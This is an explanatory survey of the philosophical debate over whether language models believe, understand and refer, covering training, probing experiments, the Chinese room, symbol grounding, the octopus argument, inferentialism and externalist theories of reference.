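# Whether language models have stable beliefs and grounded understanding comparable to humans

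## What a language model is, and what belief, understanding and grounding mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use language models to answer questions about chemistry, tax law and other people's feelings, fluently and often correctly. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether such systems believe or understand their answers, partly because they use "believe" and "understand" to mean different things. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions about meaning and mind.

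### How developers make a language model

A neural network turns its input into numbers, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and produces a number for each possible output. Its weights are the settings of that arithmetic, and training adjusts them. Its activations are the numbers the layers produce while the network processes a particular text.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, and its cuts often ignore grammar. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". For Pythia-70M, a small research model, "uphold" is one token and "upholds" is two (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*). Most common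 verbs have a separate token for each form, so the model has to learn the added s in English as hundreds of pairs of tokens.

Given the unfinished sentence "The key next to the cabinets", a language model converts the tokens into activations. A mechanism called attention mixes information between them, so the activations at "cabinets" also contain information about "key". From the activations at the last token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) reports a probability of 0.51 for "is" and 0.06 for "are", which leaves 0.43 for all other tokens. Software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. If it picks "is", the whole computation runs again on "The key next to the cabinets is", which might produce "missing", and then again on the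 longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

Pretraining runs the same computation on text that people have already written. The model computes P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of the token that came next, and the training program calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. With the figures above, the loss would be −ln 0.51, about 0.67, if the text continued with "is", and −ln 0.06, about 2.8, if it continued with "are". The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over what are often trillions of words of text. The loss does not measure whether the text is true. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, and may continue a question with more questions.

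Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of requests with good replies, and then on people's rankings of its own replies, which makes it more likely to produce the kinds of reply people prefer. They have since added tasks that a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass a test, and they reward whatever text leads to a correct result. This kind of training produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes input for the next, so these models can solve multi-step problems that a single pass through the network cannot. But the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right.

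Several of the best-known arguments in this debate date from around 2020 and concern a system that only predicted text. In one, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages. Today's leading systems are different. Many take in images, audio or video, which they convert into tokens. Developers connect them to search engines, databases and other programs, so a model's output can trigger actions and the results can come back as new input. Their training has also rewarded correct results as well as likely words.

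Anyone who argues from next-token prediction alone therefore has to explain why the rest makes no difference. Pretraining minimises prediction error, but it doesn't follow that the trained system only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, but it doesn't follow that animals only reproduce. Avoiding the fallacy doesn't prove that models have beliefs or understanding. That question has to be settled by examining the trained system rather than its training objective.

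### Belief

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. Most beliefs are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A belief differs from a wish or a supposition in its function. A woman who believes that it is raining represents the world as being a certain way, and she can be wrong. She takes an umbrella if she also wants to stay dry and thinks umbrellas help. She infers that the washing on the line is wet. When she looks out and sees sunshine, she stops believing that it is raining. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines belief by the same functions: it typically responds to evidence, guides action and serves as a fixed point in reasoning.

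Philosophers disagree about what has to lie behind this pattern. Representationalists think a belief involves something stored in the head that stands for a state of affairs and helps to cause the behaviour. Dispositionalists think the pattern of actual and potential behaviour is enough, whatever produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer, and behaves in every way like someone who believes that returns are due on April 15. A dispositionalist can credit him with the belief because of how he behaves, but a representationalist would also need to know what is going on inside him. Much of the argument about language models repeats this disagreement, because an experimenter who sides with the dispositionalists need only examine what the model writes, while one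 who doesn't has to look at its activations.

People's beliefs fill these roles imperfectly. People often hold on to religious and political convictions, and to clinical delusions, despite evidence against them. Some theorists hold that people store beliefs in separate fragments, so a person can correct one belief and still hold others that contradict it. A fair comparison therefore holds language models to the standard that people actually meet.

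Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences differ from the probabilities that a language model computes. The 0.51 for "is" measures how likely that word is to come next, and it drops when another wording would do as well, even if nothing has become less likely to be true. Millière and Buckner report an argument by the philosophers Keeling and Street that there is no reliable way to infer a credence in a proposition from the probability of a token.

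A belief is stable to the extent that it persists across wordings, settings and challenges that bring no evidence against it. Revision is changing a belief in response to evidence. For example, a weather forecaster may stay 60% confident of rain when colleagues complain without offering evidence, then move to 90% when the radar picture changes. She would fail at stability if she gave in to the complaints, and at revision if she ignored the radar. Researchers therefore can't distinguish good revision from poor stability if they only count how often answers change.

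### Grounding and understanding

Grounding is the connection between a word, or an inner state, and the thing in the world that it is about. Stevan Harnad posed the problem in 1990 using a dictionary, where looking up a word leads to more words without ever reaching the things they refer to. A model trained only on text seems to have the same problem. Whether it does depends on what makes the connection, which could be sight and touch, or a chain of use that runs back through other speakers to somebody who saw the thing.

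"Understanding" covers several abilities. Understanding the word "cabinet" means being able to apply it to the right objects and knowing how it relates to "cupboard" and "drawer". Understanding a situation means keeping track of where things are and what follows. For example, if someone carries the cabinets into the next room and leaves the key behind, the key is no longer next to the cabinets. Understanding a principle means grasping why something holds, well enough to apply it to a new case. Someone who knows how the notches on a key lift the pins in a lock can work out what happens after a notch wears down. A person can have one of these abilities without another. A child can follow where the key went without knowing how locks work, and a locksmith abroad may understand a lock but not know the local word for it.

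None of these definitions mentions consciousness, which concerns whether there is anything it is like to be the system. In a 2024 survey that Millière and Buckner cite, 67 per cent of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, whereas most philosophers and cognitive scientists think current models are unlikely to have any. Most arguments about belief don't depend on settling this, because people can believe for years that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey while hardly ever consciously thinking about it. But some philosophers tie real understanding to conscious experience, so they can't decide whether a model understands without considering whether it is conscious.

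### Performance and competence

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, a speaker's ability, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Subject-verb agreement shows why people who test language models need this distinction. A model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun would always complete "The key" with "is", so it would appear to follow the rule that verbs agree with their subjects. "The key next to the cabinets" separates the rule from the shortcut because the subject is singular but the noun nearest the verb is plural. The result of 0.51 against 0.06 fits the rule.

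Better evidence comes from controlling a model's training text. Millière and Buckner describe models trained on text in which the subject and verb were always side by side. These models still got subject-verb agreement right when many words came between the two. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), however, points to trouble with agreement in more complex sentences and raises the possibility that models rely on piecemeal shortcuts. But people find the same sentences difficult, and nobody concludes from this that people lack the rule.

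A model can also fail a test of an ability it has. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always means a missing ability. For example, a small model may give the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability but fail when asked which one is grammatical, because answering the question takes an extra skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that comparisons with people can also be unequal, since human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while the model gets only the question.

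### Probes and interventions

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone how a model arrived at its answer, so they also examine its activations. To do this, they train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. To study subject-verb agreement, they collect sentences with singular and plural subjects and record the activations at some layer as a list of numbers r. They then fit θ and b so that σ(θ·r + b) gives the probability that the subject is singular, where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

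*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) did this with BERT, an older model that fills in blanked-out words. Its probes removed nearly all uncertainty about whether a noun was singular or plural. The paper also warned that a model may well ignore information it contains. Similarly, a thermometer can measure the heat coming off a computer, but the computer does not use that heat to calculate.

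An intervention is a deliberate change that researchers make to a model's activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. When Lasri and colleagues erased the number information that their probes had found, BERT got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Agreement did not suffer when they erased a different set of directions at the noun, the ones that mark number on verbs, so the damage came from losing the specific information the probes had found.

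Schiffman reversed the information instead of erasing it. Schiffman found a single axis q along which singular and plural differ, then replaced the activations h with h − 2[(h − μ)·q]q, where μ is their average. This flips only the part of h that lies along q. After the flip, the probability of "is" following "The key next to the cabinets" was 0.01, and the probability of "are" was 0.75. The flip reversed the preference for singular or plural verbs in all six models in the study, which had between 124 million and 32 billion weights.

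An intervention can change a model's output in the expected way without showing how the model normally produces it. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found an internal feature that strongly promotes plural verbs when an experimenter switches it on. But the model does not use this feature to match a verb to its distant subject in the type of sentence they had been testing, such as "The men that the dog sees". Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this problem by planting hidden pathways that were inactive on every ordinary test sentence in four models. They ran a standard search for effective interventions on a task of choosing "he" or "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful interventions got most of their effect from the planted pathway.

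In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found almost no such successes, at most 0.8 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent looked suspect on agreement when they excluded the directions that normally show grammatical number from the search. Interventions are still much better evidence of use than probes, and even better when researchers check that the later layers behave as they do on ordinary text.

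A belief must also be capable of being false, and Millière and Buckner describe a way to test for this. Suppose a model continues "The key next to the cabinets" with "are". If a probe classifies the subject as plural at that point, and resetting the activations to singular restores "is", the mistake probably came from a wrong inner state rather than a later processing error. The test assumes an account of the state's function, which they look for in the training that selected it. Because the test covers only grammar, researchers would need different experiments to find states about actual keys and cabinets and to show that those states play the other roles of belief.

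### Four positions

Some argue that a system trained only on text cannot understand what the text is about, because nothing in the training connects words to things. Others reply that words learned from text can have meaning, either because they inherit their reference from the text's writers or because much of meaning lies in how words relate to one another. Some make the stronger claim that language models have beliefs, citing either the models' inner states or how well talk of belief explains their behaviour. A fourth view is that a chatbot's replies belong to a persona, the character the model presents in conversation, and that the model itself has no opinions. Some of these views are compatible. For example, a model's word "Paris" might refer to Paris while the model believes nothing about the city, and a model that plays characters might still have inner states that track the truth.

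The disagreement is partly about definitions and partly about facts that experiments can test. The factual questions include whether learning to predict text rewards accuracy, and whether models have internal states that track the truth even when their replies do not. Another is whether models represent how a situation is laid out and use that representation to plan. Experiments on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello made this question famous. Other questions compare models with people, including whether a model's answers stay consistent under rewording and pressure, whether they change with evidence as human beliefs do, and how much people learn through their senses that text leaves out.

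## The case that text alone cannot give understanding

Some sceptics think no computer program could understand anything, whatever it learned from. Others think a machine could understand language, but not by learning from text alone. People often confuse these views, but only the first rules out understanding in a model that is also trained on images.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) defends the first view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His target was a set of programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people would infer that he didn't eat it, although this isn't stated in the story, and the programs could make the same kind of inference. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

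Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the signs by their shapes. The writing includes a story and questions about it, but he doesn't know this. He follows the rules and passes back signs that the people outside read as answers. With good enough rules, his answers look just like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he understands. He understands none of the Chinese, although he does everything that a computer running the rules as a program would do. He concludes that the computer doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has rules for handling signs (syntax) but nothing that gives the signs a meaning (semantics).

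According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not know a word of Chinese. Some defenders say that he now has two systems in his head. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the other knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit the second with understanding is that its answers are right, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough.

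Even if the man memorises the system, his ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands it, because a process can run entirely inside a person without the person knowing what it represents. For example, people's brains work out distances from small differences between the images in their two eyes, and hardly anyone could say how.

The example is also persuasive partly because of its scale. A language model with 32 billion weights does roughly 64 billion steps of arithmetic for each token. A man who did one step a second would need about 2,000 years to produce a single token, and it's hard to trust anyone's intuition about what such a procedure would amount to. Searle could fairly reply that size makes no difference in principle, but he would then be assuming that handling signs by their shapes can never produce meaning, which the story was supposed to establish.

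Searle argues that running a program is never enough for understanding. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he thinks an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could understand Chinese. He thinks only experiments could show whether other materials could have those powers.

### The symbol grounding problem

In his symbol grounding problem, Harnad starts from the same room but asks what would have to be added for the symbols to be understood. Suppose an English speaker tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. She looks up the sign for "horse" and finds a string of signes which, unknown to her, mean "large animal with a mane that people ride". When she looks up the first of these, she finds another string. After some months she may notice that the sign for "horse" keeps turning up in the entries for "saddle" and "stable". She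 may even be able to recite every definition, but she still couldn't point to a horse when shown the sign for one.

Harnad thought that this learner's task was difficult but perhaps possible. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, because they already speak a language and know what people tend to write about. But he thought that a learner with only the dictionary, and no first language or experience of the world, could never get started. He thought that a computer model of the mind built purely from symbols is in the same position.

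Harnad's solution was to connect some words to perception. A learner who has seen horses can pick out the features that distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and she can learn to recognise stripes in the same way. If someone then tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she will recognise the first zebra she sees. Most of a vocabulary can therefore come from text, provided that perception grounds some of it. Harnad did not object to neural networks themselves, and suggested them as a good way to learn the connection between names and sensory input.

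### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the grounding problem into an argument about language models. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) It has four premises, the last of which they leave partly implicit:

1. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intention that someone can use it to convey. To understand e is to work out i.
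3. The training data of a language model contain only form, so they supply many examples of e and none of i.
4. A learner that sees only one side of a relation can't learn the relation.

It follows that a system that learns only from form can't learn meaning. "Open the window!" might occur a million times in the training text, but the text never contains the window or what the speaker wanted. More text wouldn't help, because it would only add more form.

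They illustrate the argument with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. But B used to answer similar messages about mangos and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if she survived the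 attack.

Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" They predicted that any system that learned only from form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people always have new things to say and O would need to memorise infinitely many replies. Later evidence counts against this prediction. Millière and Buckner report that leading models converse on virtually any topic, reliably pass short controlled Turing tests (in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone), and write text that appears nowhere in their training data. A system doesn't have to memorise replies if it can learn regularities and use them to generate new ones.

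It wasn't a clean test of the prediction, since post-training had already given these models more than form. They were also trained on far more than the chat of two castaways, presumably including a good deal about bears. The main claim doesn't depend on O failing, though, because Bender and Koller say that A supplies all the meaning herself even when O's reply works. They mention one result that would seem to contradict them, which is accurate translation by a system that had seen plenty of text in two languages but no translations between them. But they add that the lesson might then be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they can always give that answer, it's hard to see what a model could do that would count against them.

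### Stochastic parrots

A year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means governed by probabilities), Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked why people find a language model's text meaningful if nobody means anything by it. They answered that readers interpret all language by forming a picture of the writer, guessing what the writer knows and wants, and filling in whatever the words leave out. Readers can't easily turn this habit off, so they also apply it to a machine's output. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training text.

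Much of the paper is about the harm this can do. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. The output was fluent, so readers took it for what he had meant. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post, Bender describes the phrase "stochastic parrot" as one of several attempts to make vivid what language models do when people use them to produce text. She denies ever having said that it applies to "AI" in general.

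The 2021 paper also cited experiments, including one in which BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments but fell to chance once researchers added altered items that removed the words that gave away the answers. This was good evidence about BERT, but it is weak evidence about current models. Keller and Eisenmann report that these had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The problems there are new every year and can't be solved by spotting such words.

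### Later versions

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, proposes a "Functioning Criterion", under which a system understands only if the meanings of its inner states help to causally explain its behaviour. A model can learn that "policeman" and "man" both fit in "The ___ found the suspect" without containing anything that stands for policemen. Because people place words according to their meanings, a system that follows only word placement will seem to follow meaning. Titus thinks this best explains how language models behave, and that the post-training which produced ChatGPT probably didn't change it. She allows that experiments on a model's internal workings could show otherwise, but one such study of BERT didn't persuade her.

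Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe this dependence on human writing mathematically. They treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A person in situation h can get an answer by reading reliable texts, which yields a set of propositions P_human(h), or by prompting a model and interpreting the output, which yields P_AI(h). The model is sound when P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), and it hallucinates when its output contains a proposition that the texts don't support. People, unlike the model, can also learn from direct experience. Someone who wonders whether the snow is white or grey can go and look. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the model circumvents the grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using content that people have already grounded.

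The mathematics makes this claim precise but does not prove it, because the diagram was drawn without a route from the model to the world. People also rely on other people's words for most of what they know. Hardly anyone has seen the snow in Antarctica, but nearly everyone has seen or touched something cold, and Harnad's zebra example depends on that kind of experience. Anyone who says that the model "circumvents" the problem also concedes that its answers can be right, and right because of how the world is, even if people made the observations.

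### Does the conclusion follow from the training task?

Bender, Gebru and colleagues come close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which takes a model's training objective for a full description of what the model does. They deny that a language model's text rests on any model of the world or of the reader's mind, and they infer this from its training data, which gave it no practice in communicating ideas to anyone. But nobody can tell from the training data alone whether a network contains a model of the world. Titus asks the right question about the trained system, but her default answer has a similar weakness. She relies partly on the fact that developers optimised these models to predict text, but a very good predictor might work by keeping track of what the text is about.

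Bender and Koller's argument is better than this one because it concerns information. If the data contain nothing about one side of a relation, even a very clever learner cannot recover it. Millière and Buckner themselves accept that a model's training data plausibly limit what it can learn. So the inference is legitimate in form, and the doubtful part is the fourth premise.

Another of Bender and Koller's examples is a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but has never seen a program run. They say it couldn't work out what a program would output. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which are short checks that a given input produces a given output. Bender and Koller agreed that a model might learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if a developer had built in the ability to recognise and interpret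 them. They don't explain why a model couldn't learn that ability as it learns other patterns.

Ordinary prose can also contain the equivalent of unit tests. A novel may report that a woman asked her son to open the window and that he got up and let in some air, which gives both the request and what satisfied it. A sceptic will correctly reply that the second half is also only words. A model could learn from such sentences how requests relate to the actions that fulfil them and still have nothing that connects "window" to windows, unless the word already refers to them because of how the novelist and other people use it. The defensible part of the fourth premise is therefore narrower than Bender and Koller's conclusion. Text can teach a great deal about how the things it describes are related, but it can't put a learner in direct contact with any of them.

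### Models trained on images, tools and feedback

Bender and Koller's third premise is false of most current chatbots. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they say their argument doesn't cover systems that learn from more than form. In one of their tests, a model that has seen text and photographs, but never the two together, must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Developers now train models on pictures together with text about them, which provides the connection between the two that the model in the test lacks.

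Feedback also supplies some of what text alone lacks. When people rate replies, they show which one gave the asker what he wanted, which is the intent i in the pair (e, i). Tools supply more, because a model that writes a Java program, runs it and reads the result has evidence of what the code does, unlike the model that had only read code.

These models may still not be grounded as people are. Harnad warned that connecting a camera to a symbol system is the easy part, and that the hard part is learning to pick out the right objects. Bender and Koller cite research on how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German, and infants learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart from brief play with a live speaker but not from television. Television has pictures, so the children must have lacked something else. Bender and Koller think it was joint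 attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. These studies show only what children need, and a learner with vastly more data might manage without it.

Searle rejected the suggestion that a computer inside a robot would understand. He replied that the man in the Chinese room could run the robot too. Some of the Chinese signs would now come from a television camera, and some of those he passes out would move the robot's legs, but he wouldn't know either fact and would only have more signs to match. Searle also thought that anyone who suggests this concedes that handling symbols isn't enough without causal connections to the world. Harnad agreed that handling symbols isn't enough, but thought the right connections could solve the problem. Adding cameras and tools to a language model can therefore answer only the sceptics who asked for a connection to the world,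 and Searle's argument remains as good or bad as it was for text.

Titus extends her objection to systems such as DALL-E, which makes pictures from descriptions, because they also learn statistics, in this case about which captions go with which images. But children learn the word "dog" partly from which sights go with it. If learning from associations ruled out understanding, it would rule out much of human understanding. Her criterion therefore has to apply to what a system ends up doing with the associations.

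### Accountability

Another objection would remain even with better data. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment. An engineer who says a bridge is safe commits herself to its bearing a loaded lorry. Other people may ask for her reasons, and if she has none they will stop taking her word for it. For Brandom, words have meaning through this practice of giving and asking for reasons. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) argues that, as a consequence, when a speaker makes a stronger claim than they are entitled to make, readers treat it as established and build on it, and the speaker never answers for what those readers build.

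Brandom rejects what he calls hyper-inferentialism, the view that meaning comes only from inferences between sentences. His "strong" inferentialism also counts the situations in which people use a sentence and the consequences of using it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that text-only models fit hyper-inferentialism at most, while models that also take in images could fit the strong form.

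Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that people can use a model's output in conversation, but only people judge whether it is correct and answer for it. On this view, a speaker is accountable because she has a position among others who can challenge and penalise her, and who leave her to bear the consequences. Tests of ability cannot detect such a position, so making a model more capable brings it no closer to having one. Fenoglio applies the same argument to experiments in which models report on their own internal states with some success, because a report can be accurate without being a commitment. The argument leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system the position it lacks.

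This is plausible as an account of what it takes to make an assertion, but less plausible as one of understanding. A castaway whom nobody will ever challenge again still knows what "coconut" means. Brandom's followers can reply that she learned the word among people who corrected her. But developers correct models too, so his followers would need to explain why that correction doesn't count. If their reason is that a model has nothing to lose, their objection is now about the model's interests, not its grasp of words.

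Bender, Gebru and colleagues suggest distinguishing communicative intent from mere control over a model's output by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. They unintentionally raise a related difficulty, because under this test a new liability law could change whether a chatbot's sentences express an intent without any change to the chatbot.

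## The case that words learned from text can have meaning

People can refer to things they have never encountered. Someone who has read a single sentence about a dead mathematician can ask when he lived, and the question is about that man. A model's words might similarly inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. This is a reply to Bender and Koller, who conclude that their octopus has no idea what "coconut" refers to because it has never encountered one. Other philosophers look for meaning in the connections between words, or in what training selected a model's internal states to do.

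### Inherited reference

Philosophers once widely held that a name refers to whoever best fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. Saul Kripke argued against this in the 1970s, and Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a similar example. Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel gave the proof. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he plainly says something false about Peano, even though he knows almost nothing about him. If Luke's beliefs determined the reference, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true.

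Kripke explained such cases by a chain of communication. Parents name a baby and talk about him to friends, who pass the name on to others. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to the person at its start, even if she couldn't tell him apart from anyone else. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. Similarly, a man who can't tell elms from beeches relies on experts who can, so he still says something false when he points at an elm and calls it a beech. Philosophers call this view externalism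 because it holds that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply it to language models. People wrote the text a model is trained on, and their words were already linked by chains of use to Peano, water and beeches, so the text is more than a collection of shapes. A model that has learned from Luke's sentence and repeats the mistake may therefore be wrong about Peano, just as Luke is. They contrast this with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out the same sentence. The tracks don't refer to Peano, because the ants don't belong to a community that uses his name. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the main question is whether a model belongs to such a community. They don't claim to settle it, but they think the ordinary way models use language counts as evidence that they do.

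They also offer a human counterpart to the octopus. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to use it, and one day writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Most people would presumably say Izzy has referred to Peano.

### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

Izzy is a person, though, and presumably means something by what he writes. Kripke thought that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, his "Napoleon" no longer refers to the emperor. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) concludes that every link in Kripke's chain depends on a speaker's intentions, so a word's history isn't enough to preserve its reference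 in a model's output. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that models can't plausibly have them. Luke's ignorance doesn't help the case for models, because a person can intend to refer to someone while knowing nothing about him.

Ostertag also argues that history alone doesn't determine what a word refers to. Whenever people have used "water" in the presence of H₂O, oxygen has been present too, so something else must explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. This is a serious problem for the view that reference depends only on history. It is less serious for the claim that a model borrows reference, because whatever originally attached "water" to water did so long before the model existed. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if borrowing a word requires no intention,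 or if models can have the required intention.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that reference requires at most an implicit intention to follow the usage of one's community. They leave open whether models can have this intention, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who can't explain what a speech community is.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no intentions. He separates learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so he thinks a later use keeps its reference unless the speaker intends to change it, which a model without intentions can't do. Learning a name requires more than the absence of such an intention, because there has to be a reason why the learner's future use will match other people's past use. For people, that reason is their intention to follow others. Koch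 argues that a model's design fills the same role, because developers build it to pick up words and use them as they are used in its training text. He thinks Kripke should accept this, since Kripke introduced the intention to rule out cases like someone hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark.

The ants don't meet Koch's condition, because nothing connects their tracks to anyone's use of the name. But the intention Kripke requires may do more than prevent a change of subject. A critic could say that it also makes someone a user of the name, and that a machine that reliably reproduces a pattern of words is still not using any of them.

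Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, drops the requirement of an intention altogether. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp appeals to involuntary reference and to children's competence with words, and argues that mechanically repeating a word can pass on its reference. A man who mutters his sister's name in his sleep has arguably referred to her, although he intended nothing. Koch could accept this example, because the man learned the name while awake. Small children are a better example for Pepp, because they repeat a name before they can intend anything about how other people use it. If the child's word refers, it is hard to insist that a model's words need an intention to refer.

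### Photocopies and new names

A photocopier has no intentions, yet the name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call the meaning of the biographer's own words basic and the meaning of the copy derivative. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had described language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have already produced. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into what they call bibliotechnism, the view that models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If so, any meaning in their output must be derivative.

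But models also write sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how those could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. One picks words at random from human writing. Each word it copies may refer to something, but if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole has no meaning because the words came together by chance. Another program takes a sentence a person wrote and replaces the name. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of the original sentence.

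They argue that language models preserve a broader property, which they call intelligibility. A sentence, true or false, is intelligible if someone could understand it according to the conventions of the language. Their rough test is whether a model would produce intelligible text if trained on intelligible text, and gibberish if trained on gibberish. Language models pass this test, so their new sentences can inherit both the meanings of the words and whatever binds the words together.

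Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for this position. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, sat on the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. Nobody had used it for him before, so the model had no earlier reference to copy. They think the problem is more serious when a model draws a picture with typed characters and names its parts, because those parts didn't exist until the model drew them.

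Human intentions might fill the gap, but Lederman and Mahowald find a difficulty wherever they look for them:

- **The developers.** A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended the numbers to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if only the chatbot's new names referred.
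- **The raters in post-training.** Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could also coin names well enough.
- **The user.** A random process could have produced the same request, and the reply would seem just as meaningful.
- **The readers.** Perhaps text has meaning if people can learn something by interpreting it. But then a frog that had evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on the night before a rainy day would be using an English word.

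Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are some evidence that models have intentions, at least on the interpretationist view that a system has whatever attitudes explain its behaviour well. Millière and Buckner describe Pepp's alternative as a more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy with keeping bibliotechnism and denying that the new names refer.

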